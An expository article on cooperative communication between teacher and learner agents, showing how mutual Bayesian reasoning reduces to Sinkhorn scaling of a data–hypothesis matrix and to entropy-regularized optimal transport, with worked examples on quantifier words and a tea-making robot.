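# Cooperative communication as Sinkhorn scaling and optimal transport

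## Teacher, learner and the matrix they share

In cooperative communication, one agent chooses evidence to convey something to another, who interprets it knowing that the first chose it for that purpose. Linguists study this in conversation, developmental psychologists in how children learn from adults, and roboticists in machines that learn from a person's demonstrations. Each field has its own computer models of the exchange. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that many of these models are versions of a single calculation on a single table of numbers.

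The *teacher* is the agent who chooses and the *learner* is the agent who interprets, whether or not they are in a classroom. The teacher has in mind a *hypothesis* from a finite list that both agents know. The teacher cannot communicate it directly but can show or say one *datum* from a second finite list, and the learner has to infer the hypothesis from that datum.

Suppose three apples lie on a table, each of them red or green. A speaker who has looked at them says that none, some or all of the apples are red, and a listener tries to infer how many are. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, use this example to study quantifier words. They take the literal meaning of "some" to be "at least one", so the word is true even when all three apples are red. With words as data and numbers of red apples as hypotheses, the literal meanings fill a table:

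| | 0 red | 1 red | 2 red | 3 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "some" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "none" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a *data–hypothesis matrix*, M. Each row is a datum, each column is a hypothesis, and each entry is a non-negative number measuring how well the datum fits the hypothesis before either agent reasons about the other. The entries here are 0 or 1 because each sentence is either true or false of the apples, but they can also be fractions, for example when measurement noise makes it uncertain whether a datum fits.

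The same kind of table applies to learning values. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, point to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to learn what a person wants by watching them. The data are the person's moves, and the hypotheses are their possible goals. For example, a household robot might watch someone make tea without knowing whether they want it black (h1) or with milk (h2). The person can start by filling the kettle (d1), which fits both goals, or by fetching the milk (d2), which fits only the second. With a row for each move and a column for each goal, the matrix is A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

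The set-up also includes two lists of probabilities. The *prior over hypotheses*, c, is the learner's degree of belief in each hypothesis before any datum arrives. The *prior over data*, r, is the teacher's inclination towards each datum before considering what it would convey. Wang and colleagues give a lower prior to a datum that takes the teacher more effort to produce. M, r and c together form the *common ground*, the knowledge that the theory assumes both agents share. Wang and colleagues themselves call it implausible that any two agents share all of it exactly.

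### Bayes's rule on a matrix

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. To apply the rule to a matrix, the learner takes the row for the observed datum and multiplies each entry by the prior of its column. The learner then *normalizes* the row, dividing each entry by the row's total so that the row sums to one.

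A *literal learner* does only this to M, ignoring that somebody chose the datum in order to teach. If all four numbers of red apples are equally likely beforehand, a literal learner who hears "some" gives probability 1/3 each to one, two and three red apples. If instead each apple independently had an even chance of being red, the prior c is (1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8) and the same word yields 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. In neither case does the learner infer, as most listeners would, that some but not all of the apples are red.

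The teacher's rule mirrors the learner's. To choose data, the teacher takes the column of M for the intended hypothesis, multiplies each entry by the prior of its row, and normalizes the column. With equal priors, a teacher who applies this to A and wants milk will fill the kettle half the time and fetch the milk half the time. Both actions are consistent with wanting milk, but only fetching it helps the learner infer that.

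The robot, as a literal learner, again starts with equal priors. If the person fetches the milk, the robot becomes certain of h2. If the person fills the kettle, the top row of A normalizes to (1/2, 1/2) and the robot learns nothing. A person who wants black tea can't convey this to the robot, because the only move that fits h1 fits h2 equally well.

A better assumption about where data come from helps somewhat. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish two such assumptions. Under *weak sampling*, an example is drawn at random from everything available and someone then labels it correctly, which gives the even split above. Under *strong sampling*, the example is drawn at random only from those that are true of the hypothesis. Filling the kettle then has probability 1 under h1 and 1/2 under h2, so the robot's belief in black tea rises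 to 2/3. Neither assumption describes a person who is trying to be understood, because both leave the choice of example to chance.

The agents remove the ambiguity by taking each other into account. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto explain how, using this same matrix. A cooperative teacher who wants to convey h2 will avoid d1, which would confuse the learner, and pick d2. A learner who knows this can treat d1 as a sign of h1, since a teacher with h2 in mind would have picked d2.

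The numbers show the ambiguity draining away by degrees. A teacher who expects a literal learner sees that, if h2 is the goal, filling the kettle would produce a belief of 1/2 in it and fetching the milk a belief of 1. Choosing in proportion to those beliefs, the teacher fills the kettle with probability 1/3 and fetches the milk with probability 2/3. A learner who expects that teacher, and sees the kettle filled, compares a probability of 1 under h1 with 1/3 under h2 and arrives at 3/4 for black tea. Another exchange of expectations brings the teacher's 1/3 down to 1/5 and the learner's 3/4 up to 5/6. Continued without end, the process makes the kettle an unambiguous signal for black tea, although the two agents never agreed on a code. (Mathematicians know this alternation of row and column normalization as Sinkhorn scaling.)

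"Some" acquires its everyday sense in the same way. With equal priors, a speaker who has seen three red apples and expects a literal listener says "all" three times in four and "some" once in four. A listener who expects this gives three red apples a probability of only 1/9 after hearing "some", down from 1/3. The online textbook *Modeling pragmatic inference* stresses that this inference depends on the word the speaker could have used but did not. Without the row for "all", a listener who hears "some" again gives one, two and three red apples equal probability.

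### The cooperative inference equations

Two equations describe a teacher and learner whose expectations of each other have settled. Together they are *cooperative inference*:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) · c(h) / [sum over all hypotheses h′ of T(d | h′) · c(h′)]

T(d | h) = L(h | d) · r(d) / [sum over all data d′ of L(h | d′) · r(d′)]

L(h | d) is the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis h after receiving datum d. T(d | h) is the probability that the teacher picks datum d when trying to convey h. The priors c(h) and r(d) are the entries of c and r for h and d. The sums in brackets only make the probabilities add up to one. Each line is Bayes's rule with the other agent's behaviour as the evidence term, so the learner's belief depends on how the teacher chooses data, and the teacher's choice depends on what the learner would believe.

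M appears in neither equation, and Shafto and colleagues note that such a system generally has more than one solution. The tea example has many if both priors are uniform. One is the convention just described, in which the kettle means black tea and the milk means milk. The reverse convention, in which fetching the milk means black tea, also satisfies the equations, as does a useless pair in which the person moves at random and the robot always stays at even odds. The matrix determines which solution the agents reach, because their reasoning starts from it. A's entry for fetching the milk and black tea is zero, and normalizing leaves zeros unchanged, so the agents cannot reach the reverse convention.

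Shafto and colleagues describe the outcome of the recursion, and they allow that the mind may reach it by a process with no explicit recursion. The equations therefore don't assume that people reason in endless loops.

Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman introduced the approach in a 2008 conference paper, *Teaching Games*, and developed it with Thomas Griffiths in the 2014 article. They use the learner's equation above, but their teacher picks data in proportion to L(h | d) raised to a power α, with no separate prior over data. A large α gives a teacher who picks only the best examples, and α = 0 gives one who picks at random among the examples that fit. They set α to 1 throughout their experiments, which gives exactly the second equation above when r is uniform.

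One of those experiments was the rectangle game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle from those points. Many rectangles contain any two given points, so the points alone are weak evidence. The model predicts that a helpful teacher who marks two inside points will put them in opposite corners, and that a learner will draw the tightest rectangle around them. Eighteen students played the teacher, and after an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points they chose fell in the corner regions. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points also drew rectangles with the points in the corners. No participant had a live partner, however, so the results concern what each side expects of the other, not how well a real pair communicates.

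Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, applied the same pair of equations to preschool children, and their first experiment has much the same structure as matrix A. An adult showed children a toy that squeaked when someone pulled a tube. This demonstration is consistent with a toy that only squeaks and with one that does other things too. But a helpful teacher would have shown any other functions, so a child who reasons cooperatively should conclude that there are none. The toy had three more. Children who saw a deliberate demonstration found 0.72 of the three on average, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 for children who saw an interrupted demonstration, an apparently accidental one or none. The inference that leads the learner to h1 in the tea example misled these children because the adult was not choosing evidence as the model assumes.

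In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain the difference by the learner's prior over hypotheses. A teacher fits the evidence to what the pupil already believes, and a child can expect another child to start from similar beliefs.

In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) studied the model mathematically. They wrote both equations as Bayes's rule, with a prior on each side, and recognized that under uniform priors the back-and-forth is just repeated normalization of M, so they could use decades of existing theorems. They also gave a way to score the result.

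### Measuring whether the message gets through

The *cooperative index* (CI) is the probability, averaged over hypotheses, that the learner infers the one the teacher meant. For each hypothesis, multiply the probability that the teacher picks each datum by the probability that the learner then gives to the right hypothesis, and add up over the data. Averaging over m hypotheses gives

CI = (1/m) · [sum over all d and h of L(h | d) · T(d | h)]

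Yang and colleagues call this quantity the transmission index for any pair of agents, and the cooperative index only for a pair that has finished its mutual reasoning. Wang and colleagues call it the cooperative index in both cases. The index runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 is worse than guessing, because the learner never infers the intended hypothesis. The average weights every hypothesis equally, even where c makes some of them rare, so with uneven priors the index can differ from the pair's success rate in practice.

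For a literal pair on matrix A with equal priors, when the person wants black tea, the kettle is the only possible move, and the robot assigns probability 1/2 to the right answer. When the person wants milk, they choose the kettle half the time and the milk half the time. The robot assigns the right answer probability 1/2 after the kettle and 1 after the milk, for an average of 3/4. Averaging over the two wants gives 5/8, compared with 1/2 for blind guessing.

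A more strategic teacher cannot close the gap alone. If the person always fetches the milk when milk is the goal, but the robot still interprets actions literally, the index rises only to 3/4, because the robot guesses correctly only half the time when the goal is black tea. When both agents reason about each other, Yang and colleagues find that the index is 2/3 after one round and converges to 1 as the rounds continue.

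The mathematics behind such results also uses two measures from information theory. The *entropy* of a probability distribution P, H(P) = −Σ P log P, measures how spread out P is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of P from another distribution M, Σ P log(P/M), measures how far P departs from M and is zero only when the two are identical.

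Yang and colleagues observe that earlier work offered many models of cooperative learning but no account of when or why it should beat ordinary learning. The theory therefore has to explain when reasoning about each other helps, and by how much. Matrix A is a favorable case because one of its entries is zero, so a single datum can rule out a hypothesis. In B = [[0.9, 0.6], [0.1, 0.4]], every datum fits every hypothesis to some degree, so the learner stays unsure however long the two agents reason.

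## Mutual reasoning as repeated normalization of a matrix

Yang and colleagues solve the two cooperative inference equations together by fixed-point iteration. They take a first guess about the teacher from M and put it into the learner's equation. They then put the resulting beliefs into the teacher's equation, and repeat both steps until nothing changes.

### Equal priors

If the learner finds all hypotheses equally likely beforehand, c(h) is the same number everywhere in the learner's equation and cancels:

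L(h | d) = T(d | h) / [sum over all hypotheses h′ of T(d | h′)]

The right-hand side divides an entry of the teacher's table by the total of its row. When r is uniform, the teacher's equation likewise divides each entry of the learner's table by the total of its column. One round of mutual reasoning is therefore one row normalization followed by one column normalization. M can hold any non-negative numbers, because the first step normalizes them.

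Matrix B could describe making tea in a less tidy kitchen. A person who wants black tea (h1) usually starts by filling the kettle (d1), but one time in ten goes to the fridge first (d2) for some other reason. A person who wants milk goes to the fridge first four times in ten. The robot begins by normalizing the rows of B. The top row, 0.9 and 0.6, sums to 1.5 and becomes 0.6 and 0.4. The bottom row, 0.1 and 0.4, sums to 0.5 and becomes 0.2 and 0.8. The person then normalizes the columns of this new table, whose totals are 0.8 and 1.2. Two full rounds give:

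| | kettle, black | kettle, milk | fridge, black | fridge, milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Learner, round 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Teacher, round 1 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| Learner, round 2 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.273 | 0.727 |
| Teacher, round 2 | 0.717 | 0.297 | 0.283 | 0.703 |
| Limit | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.710 |

The limit, [[0.710, 0.290], [0.290, 0.710]], is *doubly stochastic*, meaning that every row and every column sums to one. Further normalization does not change it, so it is both the learner's table and the teacher's table. The agents get close to it quickly but never reach it. *Alternate minimization and doubly stochastic matrices* (2018) proves that a positive 2×2 matrix either reaches its limit within two normalizations or never does, and B has not reached it after two.

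Repeated normalization makes the robot more confident about black tea when it sees the kettle filled, but its confidence in milk after a trip to the fridge falls from 0.8 to 0.71. The person who wants black tea also goes to the fridge more often, 29% of the time instead of 10%. The prior over data causes these worse results, and its effect is easier to see once the priors can vary.

### Any priors

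With unequal priors the same argument works on joint probabilities. Multiply each row of the learner's table by r(d), so that the rows sum to r, and each column of the teacher's table by c(h), so that the columns sum to c. Multiplying both sides of the learner's equation by r(d) gives

L(h | d) · r(d) = r(d) · T(d | h) · c(h) / [sum over all hypotheses h′ of T(d | h′) · c(h′)]

The left side is an entry of the learner's joint table. The right side is the matching entry of the teacher's joint table, divided by its row total and multiplied by r(d). So the learner rescales each row of the teacher's joint table to sum to r(d). Multiplying the teacher's equation by c(h) shows in the same way that the teacher rescales each column of the learner's joint table to sum to c(h). Alternating these two steps is *Sinkhorn scaling*, and Wang and colleagues use this rewriting to extend the result of Yang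 and colleagues from uniform priors to arbitrary ones. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), teaching lasts many rounds, and the agents run the scaling afresh in each one.

The procedure is much older than its use in models of teaching. Idel (2016), in *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form for matrices*, traces it to telephone forecasting in the 1930s and lists half a dozen names for it, including the RAS method in economics and iterative proportional fitting. Richard Sinkhorn's theorem for positive matrices dates from 1964. Idel illustrates the procedure with a poll of which brand of a product people in various groups buy. The pollster knows the true size of each group and the true sales of each brand, and rescales the rows and columns of the poll until its totals match these figures. In cooperative inference, M takes the place of the poll, and r and c are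 the known totals.

If black tea is three times as likely as milk, with B and the uniform r unchanged, then c = (3/4, 1/4). The learner's first joint table, using the round-1 beliefs above, is [[0.3, 0.2], [0.1, 0.4]]. Scaling its columns to 3/4 and 1/4 gives [[0.563, 0.083], [0.188, 0.167]]. The rows no longer sum to 1/2, so the agents scale them again, and continue alternating between columns and rows. The limit is exactly [[0.45, 0.05], [0.30, 0.20]]. Dividing each row by 1/2 gives the robot's final beliefs, in which black tea has probability 0.9 after the kettle and still 0.6 after the fridge.

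In this limit the rows sum to r and the columns to c at the same time. The prior over data, r(d), therefore sets how often the teacher uses d overall, averaged over hypotheses, and is no longer just an initial inclination. With a uniform r, the person in the untidy kitchen must go to the fridge first half the time overall, whereas B alone has them do so only a quarter of the time. Some of the extra trips happen when the person wants black tea.

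The quota can also make a perfect code ambiguous, such as the one the agents reach from matrix A with equal priors. Suppose filling the kettle takes less effort, so that r = (3/4, 1/4), while both wants remain equally likely. The kettle must then be filled on three quarters of all occasions. People who want black tea can only fill the kettle, but they account for just half of all occasions, so the remaining quarter has to come from people who want milk. The limit is [[1/2, 1/4], [0, 1/4]], so even after unlimited reasoning, a robot that sees the kettle filled believes in black tea with probability only 2/3.

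### What the equations determine without M

A *coupling* of r and c is a joint distribution over data and hypotheses whose row sums are r and whose column sums are c. Every coupling solves the cooperative inference equations, provided all the priors are positive. To see this, take any coupling P and define the agents' behaviour from it by

L(h | d) = P(d, h) / r(d) and T(d | h) = P(d, h) / c(h)

Then T(d | h) · c(h) is P(d, h), and its sum over hypotheses is r(d). The right side of the learner's equation is therefore P(d, h) / r(d), which is L(h | d). The teacher's equation holds for the same reason, with rows and columns exchanged.

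Many couplings solve the equations. With two data, two hypotheses and uniform priors, the table [[t, 1 − t], [1 − t, t]] gives a solution for every t between 0 and 1. The two opposite conventions from the tea example are t = 1 and t = 0, and the useless solution is t = 1/2. The equations alone therefore allow any cooperative index from 1/2 to 1. With n data and m hypotheses, (n − 1)(m − 1) entries of a coupling can vary within limits, and the row and column totals fix the rest.

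Tables without zeros have no other solutions. Moving from the teacher's joint table to the learner's multiplies each row by some factor, and moving back multiplies each column by some factor. At a solution the round trip changes nothing, so every row factor times every column factor equals one. All the row factors must then be equal, and because both tables sum to one, that common factor is one and the two tables are the same coupling. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto show that when zeros split a table into separate blocks, the agents can also settle on a pair of tables that differ.

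A teacher and a learner could therefore satisfy the equations while sharing a code unrelated to how well the data fit the hypotheses. When they start from M, the outcome depends on M because they change the matrix only by rescaling it.

### The quantity that rescaling preserves

Take two rows and two columns of a table. The *cross ratio* of the resulting 2×2 block is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other. For B it is

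ρ = (0.9 · 0.4) / (0.6 · 0.1) = 6

Multiplying a row or column by a number multiplies one entry on each diagonal, so the number appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cross ratio and cancels. Every line of the table of rounds above has a cross ratio of 6, apart from rounding, and so does [[0.45, 0.05], [0.30, 0.20]], the limit with unequal priors. Idel credits Frederick Mosteller with observing in 1968 that scaling preserves the cross ratio, and counts this among the reasons statisticians give for adjusting tables this way.

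The cross ratio is the factor by which the learner's odds differ between the two signals. At the literal stage, the robot's odds of black tea against milk are 1.5 after the kettle and 0.25 after the fridge, so they differ by a factor of six. Mutual reasoning changes the odds but not this factor. With equal priors, the odds become reciprocals, √6 ≈ 2.45 after the kettle and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 after the fridge. With the prior in favour of black tea, they end at 9 and 1.5, still a factor of six apart.

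This yields a formula for the limit of any positive 2×2 matrix under uniform priors. A doubly stochastic 2×2 matrix has the form [[p, 1 − p], [1 − p, p]], so its cross ratio is p² / (1 − p)². Setting that equal to ρ and taking square roots gives p / (1 − p) = √ρ, and hence

p = √ρ / (1 + √ρ)

For B this is 2.449 / 3.449 = 0.710. If ρ = 1, the data don't distinguish the hypotheses and p is 1/2. If ρ is below 1, p is below 1/2 and the first datum is evidence for the second hypothesis. As ρ grows without bound, p approaches 1. Matrix A is this limiting case, because its zero makes the denominator of ρ zero.

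Explicit formulas for the limit are harder to find for larger matrices. Nathanson (2019), in *Matrix scaling, explicit Sinkhorn limits, and arithmetic*, worked out some symmetric 3×3 cases and described finding a formula for general positive n×n matrices as an open problem. Even for a 3×3 matrix of ones with a 2 in one corner, that corner's entry in the limit is (5 − √17)/2, about 0.438.

The cross ratios still pin down the limit when no formula is at hand. If two positive matrices have the same cross ratio in every 2×2 block, one is a rescaling of the other, and so their limits are rescalings of each other too. It remains to show that two couplings P and Q of the same r and c cannot be rescalings of each other unless they are equal. Suppose each entry of Q is the matching entry of P times a row factor x(d) and a column factor y(h). Consider

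sum over all d and h of [Q(d, h) − P(d, h)] · [log Q(d, h) − log P(d, h)]

The second bracket equals log x(d) + log y(h). Because P and Q have the same row and column totals, the differences in the first bracket add up to zero along every row and every column, so the whole sum is zero. The two brackets always have the same sign, so no term is negative. Therefore every term must be zero, and P equals Q.

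The joint distributions with the same cross ratios as M form a curved surface, and the couplings of r and c form a flat one. For positive matrices, the two surfaces meet in exactly one point. Wang and colleagues describe scaling as a path along the curved surface that ends at this point. The row and column totals leave (n − 1)(m − 1) numbers undetermined, and a positive matrix has exactly that many independent cross ratios to determine them.

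### Matrices with zeros

When M contains zeros, two-by-two blocks are not enough to describe what rescaling preserves. In [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]], for example, every such block includes at least one zero, yet rescaling still preserves a ratio of products of entries. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto therefore define cross ratios for square matrices using *positive diagonals*, each of which is a choice of one positive entry from each row and each column. This matrix has two positive diagonals. One is the main diagonal, and the other takes the second entry of the first row, the third of the second and the first of the third. The general cross ratio is the product of the entries on one positive diagonal divided by the product on another, which is 1 here. Under equal priors, the limit has 1/2 in place of each 1. If the top-left entry rises to 1.5, so does the cross ratio, and the three entries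 on the main diagonal of the limit rise from 0.5 to about 0.534.

Two square matrices are *cross-ratio equivalent* if the same diagonals are positive in both and the products of those diagonals are in the same ratios. Equivalence can be hard to spot by eye, as in the pair Wang, Paranamana and Shafto give, [[3, 2, 1], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]] and [[9, 20, 6], [0, 5, 3], [2, 0, 4]]. The first matrix has three positive diagonals, with products 3, 2 and 1. The corresponding products in the second are 180, 120 and 60.

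They prove that, under uniform priors, two square matrices that each have at least one positive diagonal converge to the same limit under repeated normalization exactly when they are cross-ratio equivalent. Without a positive diagonal, the normalization does not converge to a single doubly stochastic matrix.

First, a matrix is equivalent to its own limit. Entries that lie on no positive diagonal shrink to zero and appear in no cross ratio. Each remaining entry of the limit is the original entry times a row factor and a column factor. A diagonal has one entry in each row and each column, so the product of every positive diagonal is multiplied by the same number, the product of all the factors, and the cross ratios are unchanged. Two matrices with the same limit are therefore equivalent to each other.

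Conversely, suppose two matrices are equivalent. Then their limits are equivalent too, which means that the diagonal products of one limit are a fixed multiple of those of the other. Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp proved in 1969 that this is impossible for two different doubly stochastic matrices, so the limits must be the same.

The condition of uniform priors matters. Matrix A and the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] each have a single positive diagonal, so they are trivially equivalent, and with equal priors both lead to the perfect code. With r = (3/4, 1/4) and equally likely hypotheses, A has the limit found earlier, but no rescaling of the identity matrix can produce those totals. When zeros and unequal priors occur together, agreement on the diagonals no longer guarantees the same limit, though it is still enough that one matrix is a rescaling of the other.

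### Who starts, and from what depth

The limit is therefore the same whichever agent begins, because the learner's first step (normalizing the rows of M) and the teacher's (normalizing the columns) are both rescalings of M. Likewise, a learner who assumes weak sampling normalizes the rows of A directly, while one who assumes strong sampling normalizes the columns first. The two assumptions give different results if the agent stops there, but under equal priors both lead to certainty if the agents continue.

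Wang and colleagues also conclude that a teacher does not have to know how sophisticated the learner is at the start. The teacher may begin by imagining a literal learner, or one who has already reasoned about the teacher for one round or ten. Each imagined learner's table is a rescaling of M, so a teacher who continues reasoning from any of them ends with the same plan. This matters in practice because people rarely know how many steps ahead their partner is thinking.

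The result also applies to partners whose literal readings differ considerably. The matrix [[6, 1], [1, 1]] has a cross ratio of 6, the same as B. A literal learner who uses it gives the first hypothesis probability 0.86 after the first datum, while one who uses B gives it 0.6. With equal priors, both matrices converge to the same limit, which has 0.710 on its diagonal.

These results require both agents to reason to the limit, with the same priors and from equivalent matrices. After a single round, a teacher who started from B picks the first datum for the first hypothesis with probability 0.75, while a teacher who started from [[6, 1], [1, 1]] picks it with probability 0.63. A wrong guess about the partner's depth of reasoning also still does harm if the partner never adjusts, as in the case of the literal robot, where the index was 3/4. And if the learner's matrix has a cross ratio of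 4 while the teacher's has 6, the learner's limit has 0.667 on its diagonal and the teacher's has 0.710, and further reasoning does not close the gap.

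## The same fixed point as an optimal transport plan

Mutual reasoning leads to the one coupling of r and c that has the same cross ratios as M. That coupling also solves a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things to where people need them at the lowest total cost. Wang and colleagues build their theory of cooperative communication on the optimal transport description.

### Transport plans and the reward for randomness

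Gaspard Monge posed the original transport problem in 1781, asking how workers could move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In his version, everything at one point of the pile goes to a single destination. Some problems then have no solution, because a heap that must stay whole cannot fill two holes. Leonid Kantorovich dropped this restriction in 1942 and let mass from one source split between destinations.

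Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, illustrate Kantorovich's version with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds a given amount of a raw material, each factory needs a given amount, and a haulier charges a fixed price per unit for each route. A *transport plan* P lists how much material travels along each route. Its row sums must equal the stocks and its column sums must equal the needs, so a transport plan is a coupling. The best plan minimizes the total cost, which is the sum of C(d, h) · P(d, h) over all routes, where C is the table of prices.

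With n warehouses and m factories, there is always a cheapest plan that uses at most n + m − 1 of the n · m routes. Real traffic spreads out more than that, and in the 1960s transport researchers began to add a term that favors spread-out plans. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, brought the idea to machine learning, where its main attraction was speed. This is *entropy-regularized optimal transport* (EOT), which looks for the coupling P of r and c that minimizes

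[sum over all d and h of C(d, h) · P(d, h)] − (1/λ) · H(P)

Here H(P) = −Σ P log P is the entropy of the plan, and λ > 0 is the *greediness*, the weight of cost against randomness. (Wang and colleagues print the entropy without its minus sign, which would penalize randomness instead of rewarding it.) The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex, so there is exactly one best plan. Cuturi points out that this plan has the form x(d) · exp(−λC(d, h)) · y(h). It is therefore a rescaling of the matrix with entries exp(−λC(d, h)), and Sinkhorn scaling finds it.

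For couplings, the reward for entropy has a second meaning. Cuturi uses the identity

H(P) = H(r) + H(c) − I(P)

where I(P) is the *mutual information*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the independent plan with entries r(d) · c(h). It measures how much the datum reveals about the hypothesis. Since r and c are fixed, rewarding entropy amounts to charging for mutual information, which is an odd thing for a theory of communication to do. Any incentive to be informative has to come from the costs.

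### What a message costs

Wang and colleagues define the teacher's cost of using datum d for hypothesis h as

C_T(d, h) = −log L(h | d) + S_T(d)

The first term is the learner's surprise at the correct hypothesis h after seeing d. It is zero if the learner would be certain of h, and it grows without limit as the learner's probability for h falls to zero. The second term is the teacher's cost of producing d. The learner's cost has the same form, C_L(d, h) = −log T(d | h) + S_L(h), where S_L depends on the learner's prior over hypotheses.

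Suppose the expenses are zero and the person in the untidy kitchen (matrix B) expects a literal robot. Using natural logarithms and the robot's round-1 beliefs, filling the kettle costs 0.511 when the person wants black tea and 0.916 when they want milk. Going to the fridge costs 1.609 for black tea and 0.223 for milk. With uniform priors, a single number describes any coupling, namely the share of all occasions on which the person wants black tea and fills the kettle. Three plans compare as follows at λ = 1:

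| Plan | Share | Expected cost | Entropy | Cost minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.250 | 0.815 | 1.386 | −0.57 |
| Limit of mutual reasoning | 0.355 | 0.627 | 1.295 | −0.67 |
| Perfect code | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.693 | −0.33 |

The limit found earlier, with 0.710 on its diagonal, has the lowest total of the three. The perfect code has a lower transport cost, but its entropy is so much lower that its total is higher.

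### The coupling closest to M

The agreement is exact and holds for every positive matrix. Take −log M as the cost and set λ = 1. The objective becomes

−Σ P log M + Σ P log P = Σ P log(P/M)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M, written D(P‖M). (If M does not sum to one, dividing it by its total changes the objective by the same amount for every plan.) The best plan is therefore the coupling closest to M in this sense.

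Sinkhorn scaling finds the same coupling. Let P* be the coupling that is a rescaling of M, so that P*(d, h) = x(d) · M(d, h) · y(h). For any coupling P,

D(P‖M) = D(P‖P*) + Σ P log(P*/M)

The logarithm in the last term equals log x(d) + log y(h). Its average under P depends only on the row and column totals, so it is the same for every coupling. Setting P equal to P* shows that this average is D(P*‖M). Hence

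D(P‖M) = D(P‖P*) + D(P*‖M)

The term D(P‖P*) is positive unless P equals P*, so every other coupling is further from M.

The teacher's cost uses the literal learner's table, which is M with each row divided by its total. This division adds the same constant to every cost in a row, so the best plan doesn't change. This also holds for every later table in the recursion and for the learner's costs, so the teacher's and learner's separate problems have the same solution.

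Each normalization also solves a smaller problem of the same kind. Among all tables whose rows sum to r, the learner's row scaling gives the one closest to the teacher's current joint table. The teacher's column scaling does the same for tables whose columns sum to c. Peyré and Cuturi describe the algorithm as alternating projections of this sort.

Wang and colleagues call EOT "statistically and information theoretically optimal". At λ = 1, this means that the agents depart from M as little as r and c allow, but they may not communicate as well as they could. In the untidy kitchen, for example, the perfect code is also a coupling of r and c, and agents who cared only about being understood would choose it.

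The same caution applies to their description of the plan as a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose an observer records many pairs of datum and hypothesis, in which the data occur with frequencies r and the hypotheses with frequencies c. The observer assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from some rescaling Q of M. To find the Q that makes the record most probable, the observer maximizes Σ P̂ log Q, where P̂ is the table of recorded frequencies. Since log Q is log M plus a row term and a column term, and P̂ and P* have the same row and column sums, replacing P̂ with P* changes this sum by an amount that does not depend on Q. The observer can therefore maximize Σ P* log Q instead, which gives Q = P*.

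This is a sound result about estimating a table from its totals, but maximizing the likelihood of the observer's record is different from maximizing the chance that the learner infers the right hypothesis.

### Greediness

For other values of λ, multiply the whole objective by λ, which does not move its minimum. With −log M as the cost, it becomes

−Σ P log(M^λ) + Σ P log P = D(P‖M^λ)

where M^λ is M with each entry raised to the power λ. The agents raise the entries once and then scale as before. Cross ratios rise to the same power, so B's becomes 6^λ, and under uniform priors the diagonal of the limit is 6^(λ/2) / (1 + 6^(λ/2)):

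| λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entry | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.710 | 0.857 | 0.989 |

As λ approaches zero, every positive entry approaches 1. If M has no zeros, the plan approaches one in which the teacher's choice is independent of the hypothesis, so the learner learns nothing.

Wang and colleagues call the diagonal with the largest product the *leading diagonal*. In B it is the main diagonal, whose product is 0.36, compared with 0.06 for the other diagonal. Increasing λ raises the ratio of these products to a higher power, so the other diagonal loses its share of the plan. Wang and colleagues prove that, under uniform priors, the same happens to the non-leading diagonals of any square matrix with at least one positive diagonal. If there is only one leading diagonal, the plan approaches a perfect code as λ grows, with one datum for each hypothesis.

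Greediness does not break ties between diagonals, however. The two positive diagonals of [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]] have equal products, so its limit stays the same however greedy the agents are. More generally, greediness has no effect on a matrix whose entries are all 0 or 1, such as matrix A or the table of apples, because raising those entries to a power doesn't change them.

With unequal priors, even unlimited greed may not produce a perfect code. If black tea is three times as likely as milk and r is uniform, the plan for B approaches [[1/2, 0], [1/4, 1/4]]. The person who wants milk now always goes to the fridge, but the person who wants black tea also goes there one time in three, so a robot that sees a trip to the fridge can only give each drink even odds. Three of the plan's four entries are nonzero, the most possible at a corner of the set of couplings in a 2×2 problem.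 Peyré and Cuturi give the general rule that, as λ grows, the plan converges to the one with the lowest transport cost, or to the highest-entropy one if several tie.

High greediness also magnifies any disagreement between the two agents' matrices. Models of conversation include a similar exponent, which researchers fit to people's behavior.

### Rate–distortion theory leaves the data frequencies free

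*Rate–distortion theory*, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, has a similar objective. A sender encodes a source in fewer bits than an exact description would need and accepts some distortion. Wang and colleagues treat hypotheses as the source and data as the code, and write EOT as minimizing expected distortion plus 1/λ times the mutual information. This is correct as long as the plan must be a coupling of r and c. Shannon's problem fixes only the frequencies of the source, so the sender can choose how often to use each code word.

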